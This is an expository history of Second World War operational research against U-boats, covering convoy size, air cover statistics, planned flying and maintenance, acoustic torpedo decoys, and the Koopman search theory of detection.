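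| How the U-boats attack | Sinkings when the large convoy is found, compared with a small one | Total sinkings, compared with four small convoys |
|---|---|---|
| From inside, same number of U-boats | Half | One-eighth |
| Browning, same number of U-boats | Double | Half |
| Browning, four times as many U-boats at the large convoy | Eight times | Double |

Browning would therefore have made large convoys much less attractive, but worse than small ones only if it also brought far more U-boats to each battle. Small convoys were also vulnerable to it. When the researchers simulated attacks on TM 1, a convoy of nine tankers, the salvo usually sank most or all of them.

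The simulation also favours the U-boats in two ways. There are 16 of them, about three times the usual number in contact with a convoy, and they reach their positions without interference from the escorts. The researchers defend the lack of interference by pointing out that most of SC 107's escorts had no working radar. Blackett's advice suited the tactics the U-boats used, but it might have needed revising if the Germans had changed them.

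### Days with and without aircraft

Merging convoys also concentrates air cover. Twelve hours of flying a day can cover two convoys for six hours each or one convoy for 12. The American analysts combined this effect with those of convoy size and escort numbers, and calculated that a ship in a convoy of 90 ran about a tenth of the risk of one in a convoy of 30. They did not allow for the larger convoy's longer perimeter when counting escorts. Correcting for this makes the risk closer to a seventh.

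Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) notes that Blackett's report on convoy size also covered the value of very-long-range aircraft. The main evidence came from North Atlantic convoys between August and December 1942. Analysts used only days when U-boats were known to be in contact, and separated days with air cover from days without it.

| | Days | Ships torpedoed | Average U-boats in contact | Ships torpedoed per day |
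|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without air cover | 43 | 75 | 5.5 | 1.75 |
| With air cover | 38 | 23 | 4.9 | 0.60 |

The Air Ministry gives 24 ships for the days with cover. Either way, losses fell to about a third. (Weapons and Warfare has them falling *by* a third, which seems to be a slip.)

This is a better comparison than the one between large and small convoys, because the same convoys appear in both rows. A convoy's speed and size hardly changed from day to day, but its position did. Days without cover were mostly in mid-ocean, where the U-boats had gathered to wait and had more time to attack. Bad weather could also ground aircraft while hampering the U-boats. The figures leave out any day when aircraft prevented the U-boats from making contact at all, so they may understate what air cover achieved. These biases would have to be very large to produce the whole difference.

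The ORS used the figures to estimate how many ships an aircraft saved. At the loss rate for days without air cover, convoys would have lost about 66 ships on the 38 days with it, so air cover saved about 43. Aircraft flew an average of four sorties a day, or about 150 in all, which comes to 0.28 ships saved per sortie. An aircraft lasted about 40 sorties, so it would save 11 ships in its lifetime. The ORS raised this estimate to 16 by adding the ships saved by sinking U-boats.

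That was a powerful argument for sending more long-range aircraft, but it was based on the assumption that an aircraft spent its whole service life over convoys in contact with U-boats. A sortie to a convoy that no U-boat had found saved no ships. Intercepted German signals helped the Command to tell which convoys were in danger, and the first ORS reports on convoys confirmed that it was worth distinguishing these from the others.

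Aircraft also had to find the convoy. In late 1941 a quarter of them failed to do so, rising to 60 per cent beyond 600 miles from shore. Convoys were on average about 35 miles ahead of or behind their estimated positions and 15 miles to one side. The ORS recommended a wider search and, more importantly, the use of radio to guide aircraft to the convoy. The aircraft would transmit, and a ship in the convoy would take a bearing on it and reply with a short signal, so the convoy would break radio silence only briefly. Early attempts often failed for reasons such as wrong codes or too few operators. After more training, fewer than 1 per cent of aircraft using the method missed their convoys in the last four months of 1943.

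Visibility was only about half as good on the flights that failed to meet their convoys, and mist that hid a convoy from aircraft could also hide it from U-boats. The failed meetings are therefore not a clean natural experiment, even though the Command had meant to protect those convoys too.

### Close escort and sweeps

Before the war, planners had expected aircraft to circle close to a convoy, as the warships did. In practice, sending them out to break up the pack seemed to work better. The ORS noticed that aircraft that had failed to find their convoys still sighted many U-boats. From this and other evidence it concluded that most of the pack must be more than 20 miles from the convoy, and that patrols were still too close. If U-boats are spread evenly over the sea within 40 miles of a convoy, three-quarters of them are more than 20 miles out. The ORS proposed sweeps farther from the convoy,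 and estimated that they would be twice as valuable if aircraft first homed on the convoy so that they started from the right place.

American doctrine relied on continuous close support. A report that appeared just after the spring campaign of 1943, with analysis by the ORS, compared this with Coastal Command's sweeps. The sweeps produced 40 per cent more attacks on U-boats, and the convoys were just as safe. It is not clear how similar the convoys were in weather, distance from land or the number of U-boats nearby. Coastal Command may also have flown sweeps more often when it knew that a pack was near, which would have raised the number of attacks regardless of the method. But this would probably also have made the convoys look less safe, so their equal safety counts in favour of sweeps.

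Waters later ranked the uses of aircraft by hours flown and aircraft lost for each U-boat sunk, putting convoy escort first, support of convoys second and hunting for U-boats away from convoys last. This seems to favour the Americans, though sinkings per hour and attacks per patrol are different measures, and sweeps around a threatened convoy could count as either escort or support. The ranking does suggest that aircraft did best where U-boats had to come to them.

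Neither method fully protected convoys at night. The patrols almost completely prevented sinkings by day and halved losses on the first night, then halved them again on the second. After dark, crews could not reliably tell a U-boat from one of the convoy's escorts with the equipment they had.

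## A squadron trial of planned flying and maintenance

Coastal Command used the same aircraft for convoy escorts, sweeps and patrols, and was short of suitable ones. Walton estimates that a single attack on a U-boat took at least 55,000 man-hours of work by aircrew, mechanics and other ground staff. In 1942 the Command asked the ORS to look into "reducing maintenance" so that its aircraft could fly more. E. J. Williams started the work, and Cecil Gordon, a biologist, supervised it.

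The first reports reached the obvious conclusion that the Command needed more aircraft to go on the offensive against U-boats. The Air Ministry thinks this conclusion was important because it led to an allocation of American aircraft. A report of 15 November 1942 examined how much flying a squadron could do with the aircraft it already had. It divided an aircraft's time into flying, maintenance, waiting for spares or tools, and standing ready but not flying.

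### How a squadron can have too many aircraft ready

The RAF called the share of aircraft that were fit to fly "serviceability". The November report found that the level of serviceability at which a squadron flew most was not necessarily high, so serviceability alone was not a reliable measure of how well a squadron was doing.

The reason is that flying makes work for mechanics. Parts fail in the air, and inspections fall due after a set number of flying hours. If a squadron flies *s* sorties a day and each leads on average to *m* days of maintenance, the average number of aircraft in maintenance is

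$$U=s\times m$$

Take a squadron of 20 aircraft that flies ten-hour patrols, each of which leads to two days of maintenance.

| Sorties a day | Aircraft in maintenance | Aircraft ready | Serviceability | Flying hours in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 70% | 900 |
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 40% | 1,800 |

A squadron can keep all its aircraft ready to fly only by never flying them. With 70 per cent ready, a squadron of 20 has 14 aircraft available but uses only three a day. With 40 per cent ready, its record looks much worse, but it flies twice as much.

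The mechanics' capacity limits how much the squadron can fly. If they can work on only 12 aircraft at once, a seventh daily sortie adds an aircraft to the queue each day, and serviceability falls without any gain in flying. Low serviceability can also result from slow repairs. Three sorties a day with four days of maintenance after each would again leave 12 aircraft in the hangar and 40 per cent ready. Telling a hard-working squadron from a badly run one therefore requires its flying hours as well as its serviceability.

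The RAF made a related mistake by assigning mechanics according to the number of aircraft in a squadron. The ORS pointed out that a squadron flying 1,752 hours a month creates about twice as much technical work as one flying 876. Under the existing rule, two such squadrons with equal numbers of aircraft would have had the same number of mechanics.

### No. 502 Squadron

To measure what a squadron could do, the ORS drew up a flying plan for No. 502 Squadron, which flew twin-engined Whitleys. The squadron was to fly routine anti-submarine patrols whenever the weather was fit for flying, so that no available aircraft sat idle for lack of orders. The ORS then increased the flying in steps of one sortie per fit day until one aircraft was always waiting for mechanics, which meant that the maintenance organisation had as much work as it could handle.

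A single observer noted the state of every aircraft each half-hour. The ORS used these records to work out how long aircraft spent in maintenance and how long they waited for spares. It also tracked the mechanics' time by trade, because some mechanics could be idle even while aircraft were waiting for work. If every waiting aircraft needed an electrician, for example, the engine fitters might have nothing to do, and the squadron would need a different mix of trades more than it needed extra men.

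In three of the trial's five months, the squadron's flying per aircraft was 61 per cent above its own previous best and 79 per cent above the best average of any squadron. Its previous best was therefore about 11 per cent above that average. A peak is easier to reach than an average, but the squadron does not seem to have been an unusually poor performer with a lot of room to improve.

Choosing the best three months makes the result look better, but the squadron's previous best was a high standard for comparison. If that record was also a monthly figure, the squadron could have done no flying in the other two months and still averaged 97 per cent of it over the five months.

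The trial had no parallel control, that is, no similar squadron that carried on as before while the ORS watched it just as closely, so better weather might have contributed to the gain. The Officers Advanced Training School's *Officers advanced school* (1945), a training paper for RAF officers, gives the share of days fit for flying in England as 70 per cent over a whole year. Even if the squadron's earlier best had come in an average month and every day of the trial had been fit, the weather would have added only 43 per cent, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

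Attention from headquarters is a more serious problem. Mechanics may work faster when someone records what they are doing every half-hour, and stores may deliver spares sooner to a squadron that headquarters is watching. The Air Ministry credits most of the gain to planned flying, since the maintenance organisation changed little apart from being kept fully busy. That is probably right, though it can't be proved from the totals alone. If planning was the cause, the mechanics' records should show less idle time but about the same hours per job, whereas attention should have made the jobs themselves quicker.

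A squadron of 20 aircraft that flies 61 per cent more makes as many sorties as about 32 aircraft at the old rate, and each extra patrol also benefits from improvements such as white paint. But if losses depend only on the number of sorties, the squadron also needs replacements sooner. With the life of about 40 sorties that the ORS assumed for convoy work, an aircraft would last eight months at five sorties a month, but only five months at eight. The gain was still large, because patrols flown sooner were worth more in the middle of a campaign, but it was not quite equivalent to having 12 more aircraft.

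### Sorties lost to the weather

At the end of 1942, the Command also asked the ORS how much flying it was losing to the weather. The first study, of a single group, found that 16 per cent of planned sorties were cancelled, four-fifths of them because of weather, and another 10 per cent ended early. The ORS counted a shortened sortie as half as useful as a complete one. It estimated that the group had wanted a further 5 per cent of sorties but had not ordered them because the weather was obviously too bad.

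The table applies these proportions to 100 sorties that the group would have liked to fly.

| Reason | Sorties lost, out of 100 wanted |
|---|---|
| Weather too bad to order the sortie | 5 |
| Cancelled because of weather | 12 |
| Cancelled because of minor faults | 3 |
| Cut short because weather was closing in at base | 2 |
| Cut short because of mechanical failures and other causes | 2 |
| Total | 24 |

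The Air Ministry's "quarter of the sorties" therefore includes those lost to mechanical trouble. About a fifth of sorties were lost to weather alone. To get better figures, the Command told its groups to schedule every sortie they wanted, whatever the forecast, and to record what happened to each. In 1943, the overall proportion of sorties lost was still about 25 per cent.

This did not mean that the Command flew a quarter fewer hours than it could have. On routine patrols, a squadron could make up a lost sortie later, because over a long period its flying was limited by how much maintenance the mechanics could do. If bad weather grounds the squadron in the earlier example, its mechanics can keep repairing the 12 aircraft in the hangar, so more than the usual eight will be ready when the weather clears. Within two days, however, the mechanics will have emptied the hangar, and after that their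 time is wasted. But a battle around a convoy might last only a few days, and an aircraft that came the following week was no use.

The ORS could do little about the weather. Fog and strong crosswinds closed airfields, and rough water kept flying boats at their moorings. The section suggested better runway lighting and wider use of FIDO, a system for dispersing fog, but other commands wanted the same resources and the suggestions had little effect.

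The records were more useful for choosing bases. In 1944, when U-boats were passing between Iceland and the Faroes, the Scottish bases flew at least half of the required sorties on only about half of the days. Two groups together flew less than half of the required sorties on 27 days, because of conditions at base on ten of those days and conditions over the patrol area on the other 17. Better airfields could therefore have prevented at most ten of the bad days. The Moray Firth in north-east Scotland had particularly good flying weather. Walton notes that the ORS advised against expanding some bases nearer the U-boats' route, because worse weather there would have allowed fewer sorties than from bases further away.

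### From one squadron to the whole service

After the trial, the ORS could calculate how many hours a Whitley squadron should fly (its task) and how many aircraft and men it was entitled to have (its establishment). The ORS next had to find a method that worked for any type of aircraft. Because nobody else had experience of the system, ORS scientists also helped to design the staff organisation that ran it across the Command.

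By June 1945 the RAF was teaching the method to its officers. The Officers Advanced Training School used the example of a flying school whose airfield can handle 20 aircraft in the air at once for ten hours a day, which gives 200 flying hours a day. Of the 28 days available in a month, 70 per cent, or about 20, are fit for flying, so the monthly task is 4,000 hours. Aircraft spend about three hours in every ten taxiing and refuelling, so the flying school needs 28 aircraft in working order to keep 20 in the air.

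It also needs extra aircraft to cover for those being inspected or waiting for spares, and a reserve that the RAF called the pool. About half the aircraft in the pool were ready to fly, and the rest were waiting for maintenance. Those waiting kept mechanics busy in bad weather, and the ready ones let the school fly more when the weather improved. The pool was a more deliberate version of the queue at No. 502 Squadron.

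The new measures of efficiency were flying hours per aircraft and per mechanic. Using both made waste harder to hide. A unit that flew many hours per aircraft but few per mechanic, for example, probably had too many mechanics. The training paper also used operational research to recommend putting more men on each job. In its example, 15 men finish a minor inspection in a day and use 120 man-hours, while five men take about a week and use 160.

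A flying school was almost ideal for planning because it knew its workload in advance. The paper recognised that operational units were harder to plan for, and put Coastal Command's patrols in a middle class of "variable opportunity". Fighter and bomber squadrons, which could predict their flying least, faced "fleeting opportunity". No. 502 Squadron's steady patrols therefore suited the method, and its 61 per cent gain might not have carried over to a squadron that had to save its aircraft for emergencies.

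J. J. Vincent, who had worked with Gordon, introduced the half-hourly observations at Transport Command in 1944. At Lyneham, its main British base, observers recorded what each member of a gang was doing and found that a man on duty did seven and a half hours' work at his trade a day. This figure, with allowances for leave and sickness, gave the number of men needed for a given flying programme. The system continued after the war, and Squadron Leader Harrop (1949) described it to the Royal Aeronautical Society in *Planned Flying and Planned Servicing in the Royal Air Force*.

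### Breakdowns after inspection

Planning the flying did not reduce the maintenance required per flying hour, and some of that maintenance may have been harmful. *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* (Ignizio, 2010) discusses a finding from C. H. Waddington's history of the ORS. In July 1943, two Liberator squadrons at Ballykelly in Northern Ireland had about 40 aircraft between them. The scientists counted the repairs in each ten-hour block of flying since the last routine inspection.

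Breakdowns jumped after an inspection, then declined and levelled off at about six repairs per ten hours. Inspections took place every 50 hours, according to AOPA, the American aircraft owners' association, but breakdowns showed no sign of rising at 40 to 50 hours, when the next inspection was nearly due. If inspections had worked as intended, breakdowns should have been rarest just after one and increased as the next approached. Waddington concluded that inspection was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs".

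If each inspection causes *k* extra breakdowns and the normal rate is *b* per flying hour, inspecting every *T* hours gives an average rate of

$$b+\frac{k}{T}$$

Suppose an aircraft normally breaks down twice in 100 hours and every second inspection causes another breakdown. It will break down three times per 100 hours if inspected every 50 hours, and 2.5 times if inspected every 100 hours. The longer interval also halves the time spent on inspections.

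This works only if parts do not start to wear out soon after 50 hours, and the Ballykelly figures could not show whether they did, because every aircraft went in for inspection at about that point. The count also gives a faulty radio the same weight as a failing engine, although some inspections are mainly meant to prevent a rare disaster. Damage by mechanics may not have been the only reason for the jump, since some faults appear only in the air and crews may have looked harder for trouble on the first flights after an inspection. Ignizio writes that the ORS recommended longer intervals, clearer instructions for mechanics and changes to what they inspected, and that the Command accepted this, but he does not give the new interval.

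He also credits the changes with increasing the effective size of the Command's air fleet by more than 60 per cent. This figure looks like the result from No. 502 Squadron applied to the whole Command. The maintenance organisation hardly changed in that trial, so better inspections cannot have produced most of the gain. Ignizio treats it as a clear failure that only about half the Liberators were ready at any time, but a squadron that is flying hard may well have half its aircraft in maintenance.

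Later evidence supports both parts of Waddington's finding. Daniele Paolo Scarpazza and Joseph Hutter analysed more than 20,000 accidents to American private and other non-airline aircraft (General Aviation News, 2025). They found that the risk of an accident was 33.8 per cent higher in the first hour of flight after an inspection and stayed above normal for at least 31 hours. Because they counted accidents, crews looking harder for minor faults cannot explain the increase.

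*Aircraft Planned Inspection Policies* (Cohen, 1972) examines the effects of flying aircraft longer between inspections. In 1966 the US Air Force began inspecting its C-141 transports by the calendar, so some flew many more hours than others before their next inspection. Those that flew more seemed to perform no worse. The more reliable aircraft may have flown more, which would have hidden some of the effect of wear, but studies of two types of fighter gave similar results.

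## American analysts at naval bases and headquarters

The United States Navy entered the war with little experience of fighting submarines and few usable records. *A Short History of Operations Research in the United States Navy* (Story, 1968) describes the attack on convoy ON 67 in February 1942. A ship in the convoy picked up a U-boat's radio signal. A destroyer searched for an hour, as its standing instructions required, and then returned. U-boats torpedoed two ships that night and four more on the 24th, and the escorts sank no U-boats. The escort commander needed Washington's permission for a large change of course, which took seven hours to arrive.

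In March the Atlantic Fleet set up a small anti-submarine unit in Boston under Captain Wilder Baker. According to HistoryNet, Baker had spent two months in Britain, where he met Blackett. Story adds that Baker had come across Blackett's paper *Scientists at the Operational Level*. On 16 March Baker asked for ten civilians, five to keep statistics and five to analyse them. He admired the British analyses but thought it unwise to accept conclusions that no American could check. Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was given the job of forming the group.

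Many of the best scientists were already working on radar, rockets and the atomic bomb, but Morse knew most of the recent physics graduates of the leading universities and recruited half a dozen people in two months. The group started work in April. In June most of its members moved to Washington to join the headquarters of Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Fleet, and the group became known as ASWORG.

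### Reports that nobody expected to be read

At their first meeting, naval officers showed the scientists a room full of action reports and expected advice based on them. The scientists instead spent a week calculating the number of U-boats that aircraft should find, and the result did not match the reports. "We believed our theory, we didn't believe the reports," Morse recalled, though the theory could just as easily have been wrong.

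Morse wanted to send analysts to the bases. Baker resisted having civilians there but gave way, and five analysts were in the field by July, according to CNA, the research organisation that grew out of ASWORG. The analysts found that crews had taken little care over their reports. HistoryNet says one pilot told them he hadn't thought anybody read the reports. The analysts explained which details mattered and why accuracy was important.

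The visits confirmed that the reports were poor, but the theory still needed testing. An analyst in London later obtained complete British data on sightings and radar contacts. The group checked its calculations against this data, laboratory measurements, and trials at a naval test unit in Rhode Island.

A crew might attack only one U-boat in the whole war, so analysts could compare tactics only by combining good reports from many crews. ASWORG kept the details of each attack on punched cards in Washington, where machines could sort them by weapon, target or region. Story writes that by August 1942 the group's work had led to the Navy's first standard manual of anti-submarine search and attack.

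Analysts also worked in New York, Miami, Newfoundland, Trinidad, Brazil, Morocco and London. They collected local records, helped to plan searches and passed on questions from the officers they advised. This work took more than half of the group's effort in the first year. Analysts regularly moved between the bases and Washington, and some went to sea, including one who sailed on an escort carrier hunting U-boats.

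Analysts found that losses around Cape Town were about six times as high before convoys began as afterwards, and losses around Trinidad about ten times as high. Both ratios were larger than the fivefold difference between lone ships and convoys in American waters. U-boats leaving an area could have exaggerated the effect of convoys, but it would be surprising if that explained such a large difference in both places.

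Aircraft carrying radar receivers surveyed the waters between Spain and the Azores, and an analyst in Morocco concluded from the results that U-boats seldom used radar, if they used it at all. The attack records in Washington could not have shown this, because they covered only U-boats that had been found.

The British ORS belonged to one command and mainly studied that command's aircraft. ASWORG worked on anti-submarine problems across commands, advising on warships, naval aircraft and the Army's anti-submarine squadrons, whose work the Navy took over in the autumn of 1943. It was also larger, with about 40 scientists in 1944, compared with an ORS average of 16. Its members came from physics, chemistry, mathematics, geology and insurance, while the ORS had biologists and physiologists, who were useful for questions about lookouts.

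The American arrangement made it easier to carry a method from one coast to another, but the analysts worked in commands whose officers had not necessarily asked for them. Morse told his staff not to claim credit for successes in combat, since officers had made the decisions. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, defend this division of work, arguing that a scientist who has to make the decision finds it harder to study the operation impartially. Sternhell and Thorndike deliberately did not say which group had done which study, which is a drawback for historians.

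### The American depth setting

*Attacks by Aircraft* gives 50 feet as the common depth setting when the United States entered the war. Some bases may have used 75. By the second half of 1942, 25 feet was usual, but crews still used 50 feet in 39 of 167 attacks, nearly a quarter. The analysts' figures do not quite match HistoryNet's account, in which a change from 75 feet to 25 instantly made American attacks five times as lethal.

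| Period | Depth setting | Attacks | U-boat sunk or damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 1942 | Mostly 50 feet | 174 | 4.6% |
| July–December 1942 | 50 feet | 39 | 3% |
| July–December 1942 | Other, mostly 25 feet | 128 | About 14% |
| January–July 1943 | Usually 25 feet | 150 | 25% |

The third row is the half-year total minus the 39 deep-set attacks. Its success rate is about five times that of the second row, which may be the source of the popular figure. But the second row's 3 per cent represents a single success. If the setting had made no difference, 39 attacks would still have produced at most one success about one time in 25. The crews who kept the old setting may also have been less well trained or slower to hear of new tactics.

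Morse and Kimball make the more modest claim that analysts expected the change from 50 feet to 25 to at least triple the chance of success, and that effectiveness more than doubled within a few months. The American success rate for all attacks rose from 4.6 per cent in the first half of 1942 to 11 per cent in the second, a factor of 2.4. Even this comparison is loose, because the earlier attacks took place only in the American zone and the later ones also included the rest of the Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Morse and Kimball's example begins with Coastal Command, whose lethality also roughly doubled that year.

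The further rise to 25 per cent in 1943 came mostly from a change in targets and had little to do with depth charges. The share of attacks made on fully surfaced U-boats rose from 10 per cent in late 1942 to 35 per cent in early 1943. If crews had done as well against each kind of target as before, this change would have raised their overall success rate to about 23 per cent. Their success rate against fully surfaced boats fell slightly, from 41 per cent to 37.

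Even with the new setting, American charges often exploded too deep. Tests in early 1943 found that charges set to 25 feet went off at between 27 and 64 feet, and at about 40 feet on average. A charge exploding at 40 feet is 25 feet below a surfaced boat with its keel at 15 feet. That was too far even with Torpex, which gave the American charge a lethal radius of 22 feet. British charges, which did not have this fault, achieved between 73 and 98 per cent of the success the analysts had calculated for them, and American charges only 47 to 65 per cent. The new setting was clearly right, but the Navy needed a better fuze to get its full benefit.

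### A torpedo that steered by sound

In September 1943 U-boats attacked two convoys, ONS 18 and ON 202, with a new torpedo that turned towards the noise of a ship's propellers. They sank three escorts, at least two of them with the new torpedo, and six merchant ships. According to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, the Allies had known for months that such a weapon was coming, but had not considered that its main targets would be escorts until prisoners told them.

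Slowing down was one possible defence. A ship was so much quieter at 7 knots than at 15 that the torpedo could detect it at only a fifth of the distance. But a slow ship was an easier target for ordinary torpedoes. A ship could also outrun the torpedo, but only at more than 20 knots.

The Allies already towed noisemakers to set off acoustic mines. These were pairs of parallel steel bars that the flow of water knocked together, and they could also draw a torpedo away from a ship. The British decided to tow two side by side, about 200 yards behind the ship. The Americans preferred a single noisemaker, which was much easier to handle. Whether one was enough depended on how the torpedo steered, and nobody on the Allied side had seen the torpedo.

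The analysts worked out the torpedo's path under different assumptions. If it always points at the source of the noise, its distance from the source is

$$r=\frac{y}{\sin\theta}\left(\cot\frac{\theta}{2}\right)^{1/k}$$

Here *θ* is the torpedo's bearing from the source, measured from the direction in which the source is moving, *y* is its distance when directly abeam and *k* is the speed of the source divided by that of the torpedo. The torpedo cannot follow this path all the way if it has to turn too sharply. With a turning radius *R*, it overshoots once

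$$r<kR\sin\theta$$

For a ship at 12 knots and a torpedo at 24½ knots with a turning radius of 80 yards, that happens about 40 yards abeam. The torpedo then circles and usually approaches again from astern.

After this turn, the danger comes when the torpedo catches up with the noisemaker from behind, passes over it and points at the ship. If the torpedo can still detect the noisemaker behind it, it turns back. If not, the ship's own noise may guide it to a hit. A second noisemaker alongside the first would almost always draw the torpedo away.

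The Americans assumed from experience with similar equipment that the torpedo's sensitivity astern was no more than 30 decibels below its maximum. On that assumption, one noisemaker was enough if it was 12 decibels louder than the ship, or about 16 times as powerful. A laboratory rebuilt the listening gear of an earlier model from a prisoner's description, and measurements on the replica supported the assumption. The analysts also advised escorts to keep any U-boat more than 20 degrees off the bow, because a torpedo fired from almost straight ahead could hit the ship on its way to the noisemaker.

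In June 1944 the US Navy captured U-505 with two acoustic torpedoes aboard. Their sensitivity astern was 42 decibels below the maximum, so a single noisemaker might not protect a ship after all. In October, testers observed 20 runs of the captured torpedoes. A single noisemaker of the newest type gave good protection against the dangerous approach from astern, and an older type did equally well except in one run, when its sound was erratic. The torpedoes swung so widely that they never passed directly over the noisemaker. Shots from nearly straight ahead were still dangerous. A torpedo fired from 11 degrees off the bow hit the ship, while three fired from about 20 degrees missed by at least 100 feet.

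Engineers learned only after the war that the torpedoes swung so widely because sharp peaks in the noise of the bars interfered with the steering circuit. The analysts' advice had worked partly because of this interference, which their calculations had not included. The tests therefore supported the advice much better than the theory did, though the testers never got to try another version of the torpedo, which had a different amplifier.

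Analysts could not tell from reports from sea how well the noisemakers worked, because they did not know how often acoustic torpedoes had missed. By the end of the war, they had counted 51 probable hits by these torpedoes, 32 of them on anti-submarine ships. Seven of those 32 ships had been towing noisemakers. If ships were towing noisemakers in half of the attacks, a towing ship's risk of being hit was 28 per cent of that of a ship without one. If they were towing them in 22 per cent of the attacks, the noisemakers made no difference.

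Gregory's *Surface Ships defences* gives a total from German records of 464 acoustic torpedoes fired and 77 hits, or 17 per cent. The analysts may have missed some hits, or U-boat crews may have claimed too many, as they had in September 1943, when the Germans counted 12 escorts sunk. The total does not show which targets were towing noisemakers, so it cannot settle the question either.

The reports showed more clearly when escorts needed protection. In seven of the first 14 hits on escorts, nobody had suspected a U-boat until it was within 2,500 yards. In dangerous waters, a crew that waited for a contact before putting out the noisemaker would often have been too late.

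### Closing the Strait of Gibraltar

U-boats entered the Mediterranean submerged and in daylight, drifting with the current to stay quiet. Radar could not find them underwater. The Americans had a magnetic detector that could do so from the air, but only within about 100 yards. Morse and Kimball estimate that it covered between a fiftieth and a hundredth as much sea per hour as radar. Crews had spent thousands of hours searching the North Atlantic with it and found nothing.

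An ASWORG analyst at Casablanca saw that the detector, which looked useless on that record, would work much better in a narrow strait, because every boat had to cross the same short line. He proposed patrol patterns and obtained aircraft with the detector, and the barrier was ready in January 1944. On 24 February the aircraft detected U-761 and destroyers sank it. U-392 was sunk on 16 March. Story dates the sinking of a third boat, U-731, to the same day, while Morse and Kimball place the third sinking somewhat later.

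Morse and Kimball say the losses discouraged the Germans from trying again for more than six months. The sinkings are good evidence that the barrier worked, since the same detector had achieved nothing in the open ocean. The claim about deterrence is weaker, because the Germans might have had other reasons to send fewer boats.

### Radar that captains switched off

From late 1943 the group also advised American submariners in the Pacific, where captains feared that Japanese aircraft were homing in on their warning radar. They seemed to meet more aircraft when the radar was on, and many switched it off. The analysts compared aircraft contacts in two areas.

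| Aircraft contacts per 100 days | Radar on | Radar off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 86 | 61 | 1.4 |
| Area B | 67 | 51 | 1.3 |

The captains were right that they met more aircraft with the radar on. But the radar detected aircraft 1.4 times as far away as lookouts could, so a submarine using it should have noticed about 1.4 times as many, even if it attracted none. The figures therefore gave no sign that aircraft were homing on the radar. Some homing could still have gone undetected if captains tended to switch the radar off where they expected the most aircraft, but the close agreement in both areas makes this unlikely. The group issued studies of the question in October 1944 and March 1945, so the first had probably not convinced everyone.

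## The mathematics of searching for submarines

E. J. Williams turned Blackett's comparison of expected and actual sightings into a regular method in two reports on the Bay of Biscay, dated March and October 1942. The Air Ministry calls it the density theory. It starts from a platitude, that crews will sight more U-boats if they fly more or if there are more U-boats to see, and makes it exact:

$$u=A\,D,\qquad A=a\,h\,S$$

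Here *u* is the number of sightings, *A* the area swept and *D* the number of surfaced U-boats per square mile. The area swept is the aircraft's average speed *a*, times the hours flown *h*, times the "search performance" *S*, which is a width in miles. If a crew spotted every boat within a distance *R* on either side, *S* would be 2*R*, but crews missed many boats, so *S* was smaller.

Coastal Command's records supplied *u*, *a* and *h*, from which the ORS could calculate only the product of *S* and *D*. To separate them, it needed an independent estimate of one. In the Bay it could often estimate *D*. U-boats using the French ports crossed a channel between latitude 48° N and the Spanish coast, and the Admiralty estimated the traffic from radio bearings and other intelligence. At best, the ORS knew the density to within about 20 per cent.

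Suppose that 60 U-boats cross the Bay in a 30-day month and each spends 60 hours on the surface. That makes 3,600 boat-hours in a month of 720 hours, or an average of five boats on the surface at any moment. Morse and Kimball put the area searched at 130,000 square miles, so there is one surfaced boat for every 26,000. If crews fly 3,000 hours at 130 knots, they cover 390,000 miles. If they sight 30 boats, their search performance is

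$$S=\frac{u}{D\,a\,h}=\frac{30\times 26{,}000}{390{,}000}=2\text{ miles}$$

A crew that saw everything within ten miles on either side would have an *S* of 20 miles, so these crews are working at a tenth of the ideal. An error of 20 per cent in the density could make *S* as low as 1.7 miles or as high as 2.5, and with only 30 sightings, chance adds about as much uncertainty. The method could therefore detect a large improvement but not a small one. A constant error in the density did not affect the ORS's comparisons of one month with another.

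The ORS could use the same calculation to assess new equipment. Once it knew *S* for lookouts alone, it could work out how much a radar set added by day. The Command could never fit a new set to all its aircraft at once, so the ORS could usually compare aircraft with and without it.

### Detection as a matter of chance

The density method measures how well a search performs but does not explain why. The mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues at ASWORG developed a theory of search that provided the explanation. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) dates many of the theory's basic ideas to the spring of 1942, so they are almost exactly as old as Williams's equations.

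Koopman treated detection as a matter of chance at each glance. As Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, explains, the eye rests on one spot for a quarter to half a second, then jumps to another, and sees nothing while it is moving. Only the centre of the eye picks up fine detail, so a single glance searches a patch of roughly ten square degrees for a small target. If a lookout has to cover 1,800 square degrees of sea, each glance has a chance *g* of about 1 in 180 of finding a boat that is there. After *n* independent glances, the chance of having found it is

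$$P_n=1-(1-g)^n\approx 1-e^{-ng}$$

A lookout who glances three times a second has a 63 per cent chance of finding the boat within one minute and an 86 per cent chance within two. Even a lookout whose attention never wandered would miss more than a third of boats in plain view for a minute.

An aircraft passes most boats at some distance to one side. The lateral range, *x*, is the distance between the boat and the nearest point of the aircraft's track, and the lateral range curve *p*(*x*) gives the chance of detecting a boat at each such distance. The area under the curve is the sweep width:

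$$W=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}p(x)\,dx$$

Suppose a crew detects 80 per cent of boats within a mile of its track, 40 per cent of those between one and three miles away, and 10 per cent of those between three and five. Its sweep width, counting both sides of the track, is 2 × (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) = 3.6 miles. On average, it will find as many boats as a searcher who detects every boat in a strip 3.6 miles wide and none outside it. Williams called this quantity search performance. Koopman's theory predicts it from how people see, and the density method calculates it from the results of searches.

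For visual search, the prediction depended on the submarine's wake, usually its most noticeable feature from the air. A wake's apparent size shrinks with the square of its distance *r*. It also lies flat on the water, so a distant observer sees it almost edge-on, and for an aircraft at height *h* this reduces it by a further factor of *h*/*r*. The chance of spotting the wake in one glance is therefore proportional to *h*/*r*³, provided the aircraft is much further away than it is high. This is the inverse cube law. Adding up all the glances along a straight track at speed *v* gives

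$$p(x)=1-e^{-ch/(vx^2)},\qquad W=2\sqrt{\frac{\pi c h}{v}}$$

where *c* depends on the wake, the light and how fast the lookout glances about. With a sweep width of five miles, a crew detects 86 per cent of boats that it passes at one mile, 39 per cent at two and 8 per cent at five. Flying twice as high widens the sweep by 41 per cent. Flying twice as fast narrows it by 29 per cent, but the aircraft covers twice the distance, so it still sweeps 41 per cent more sea in an hour.

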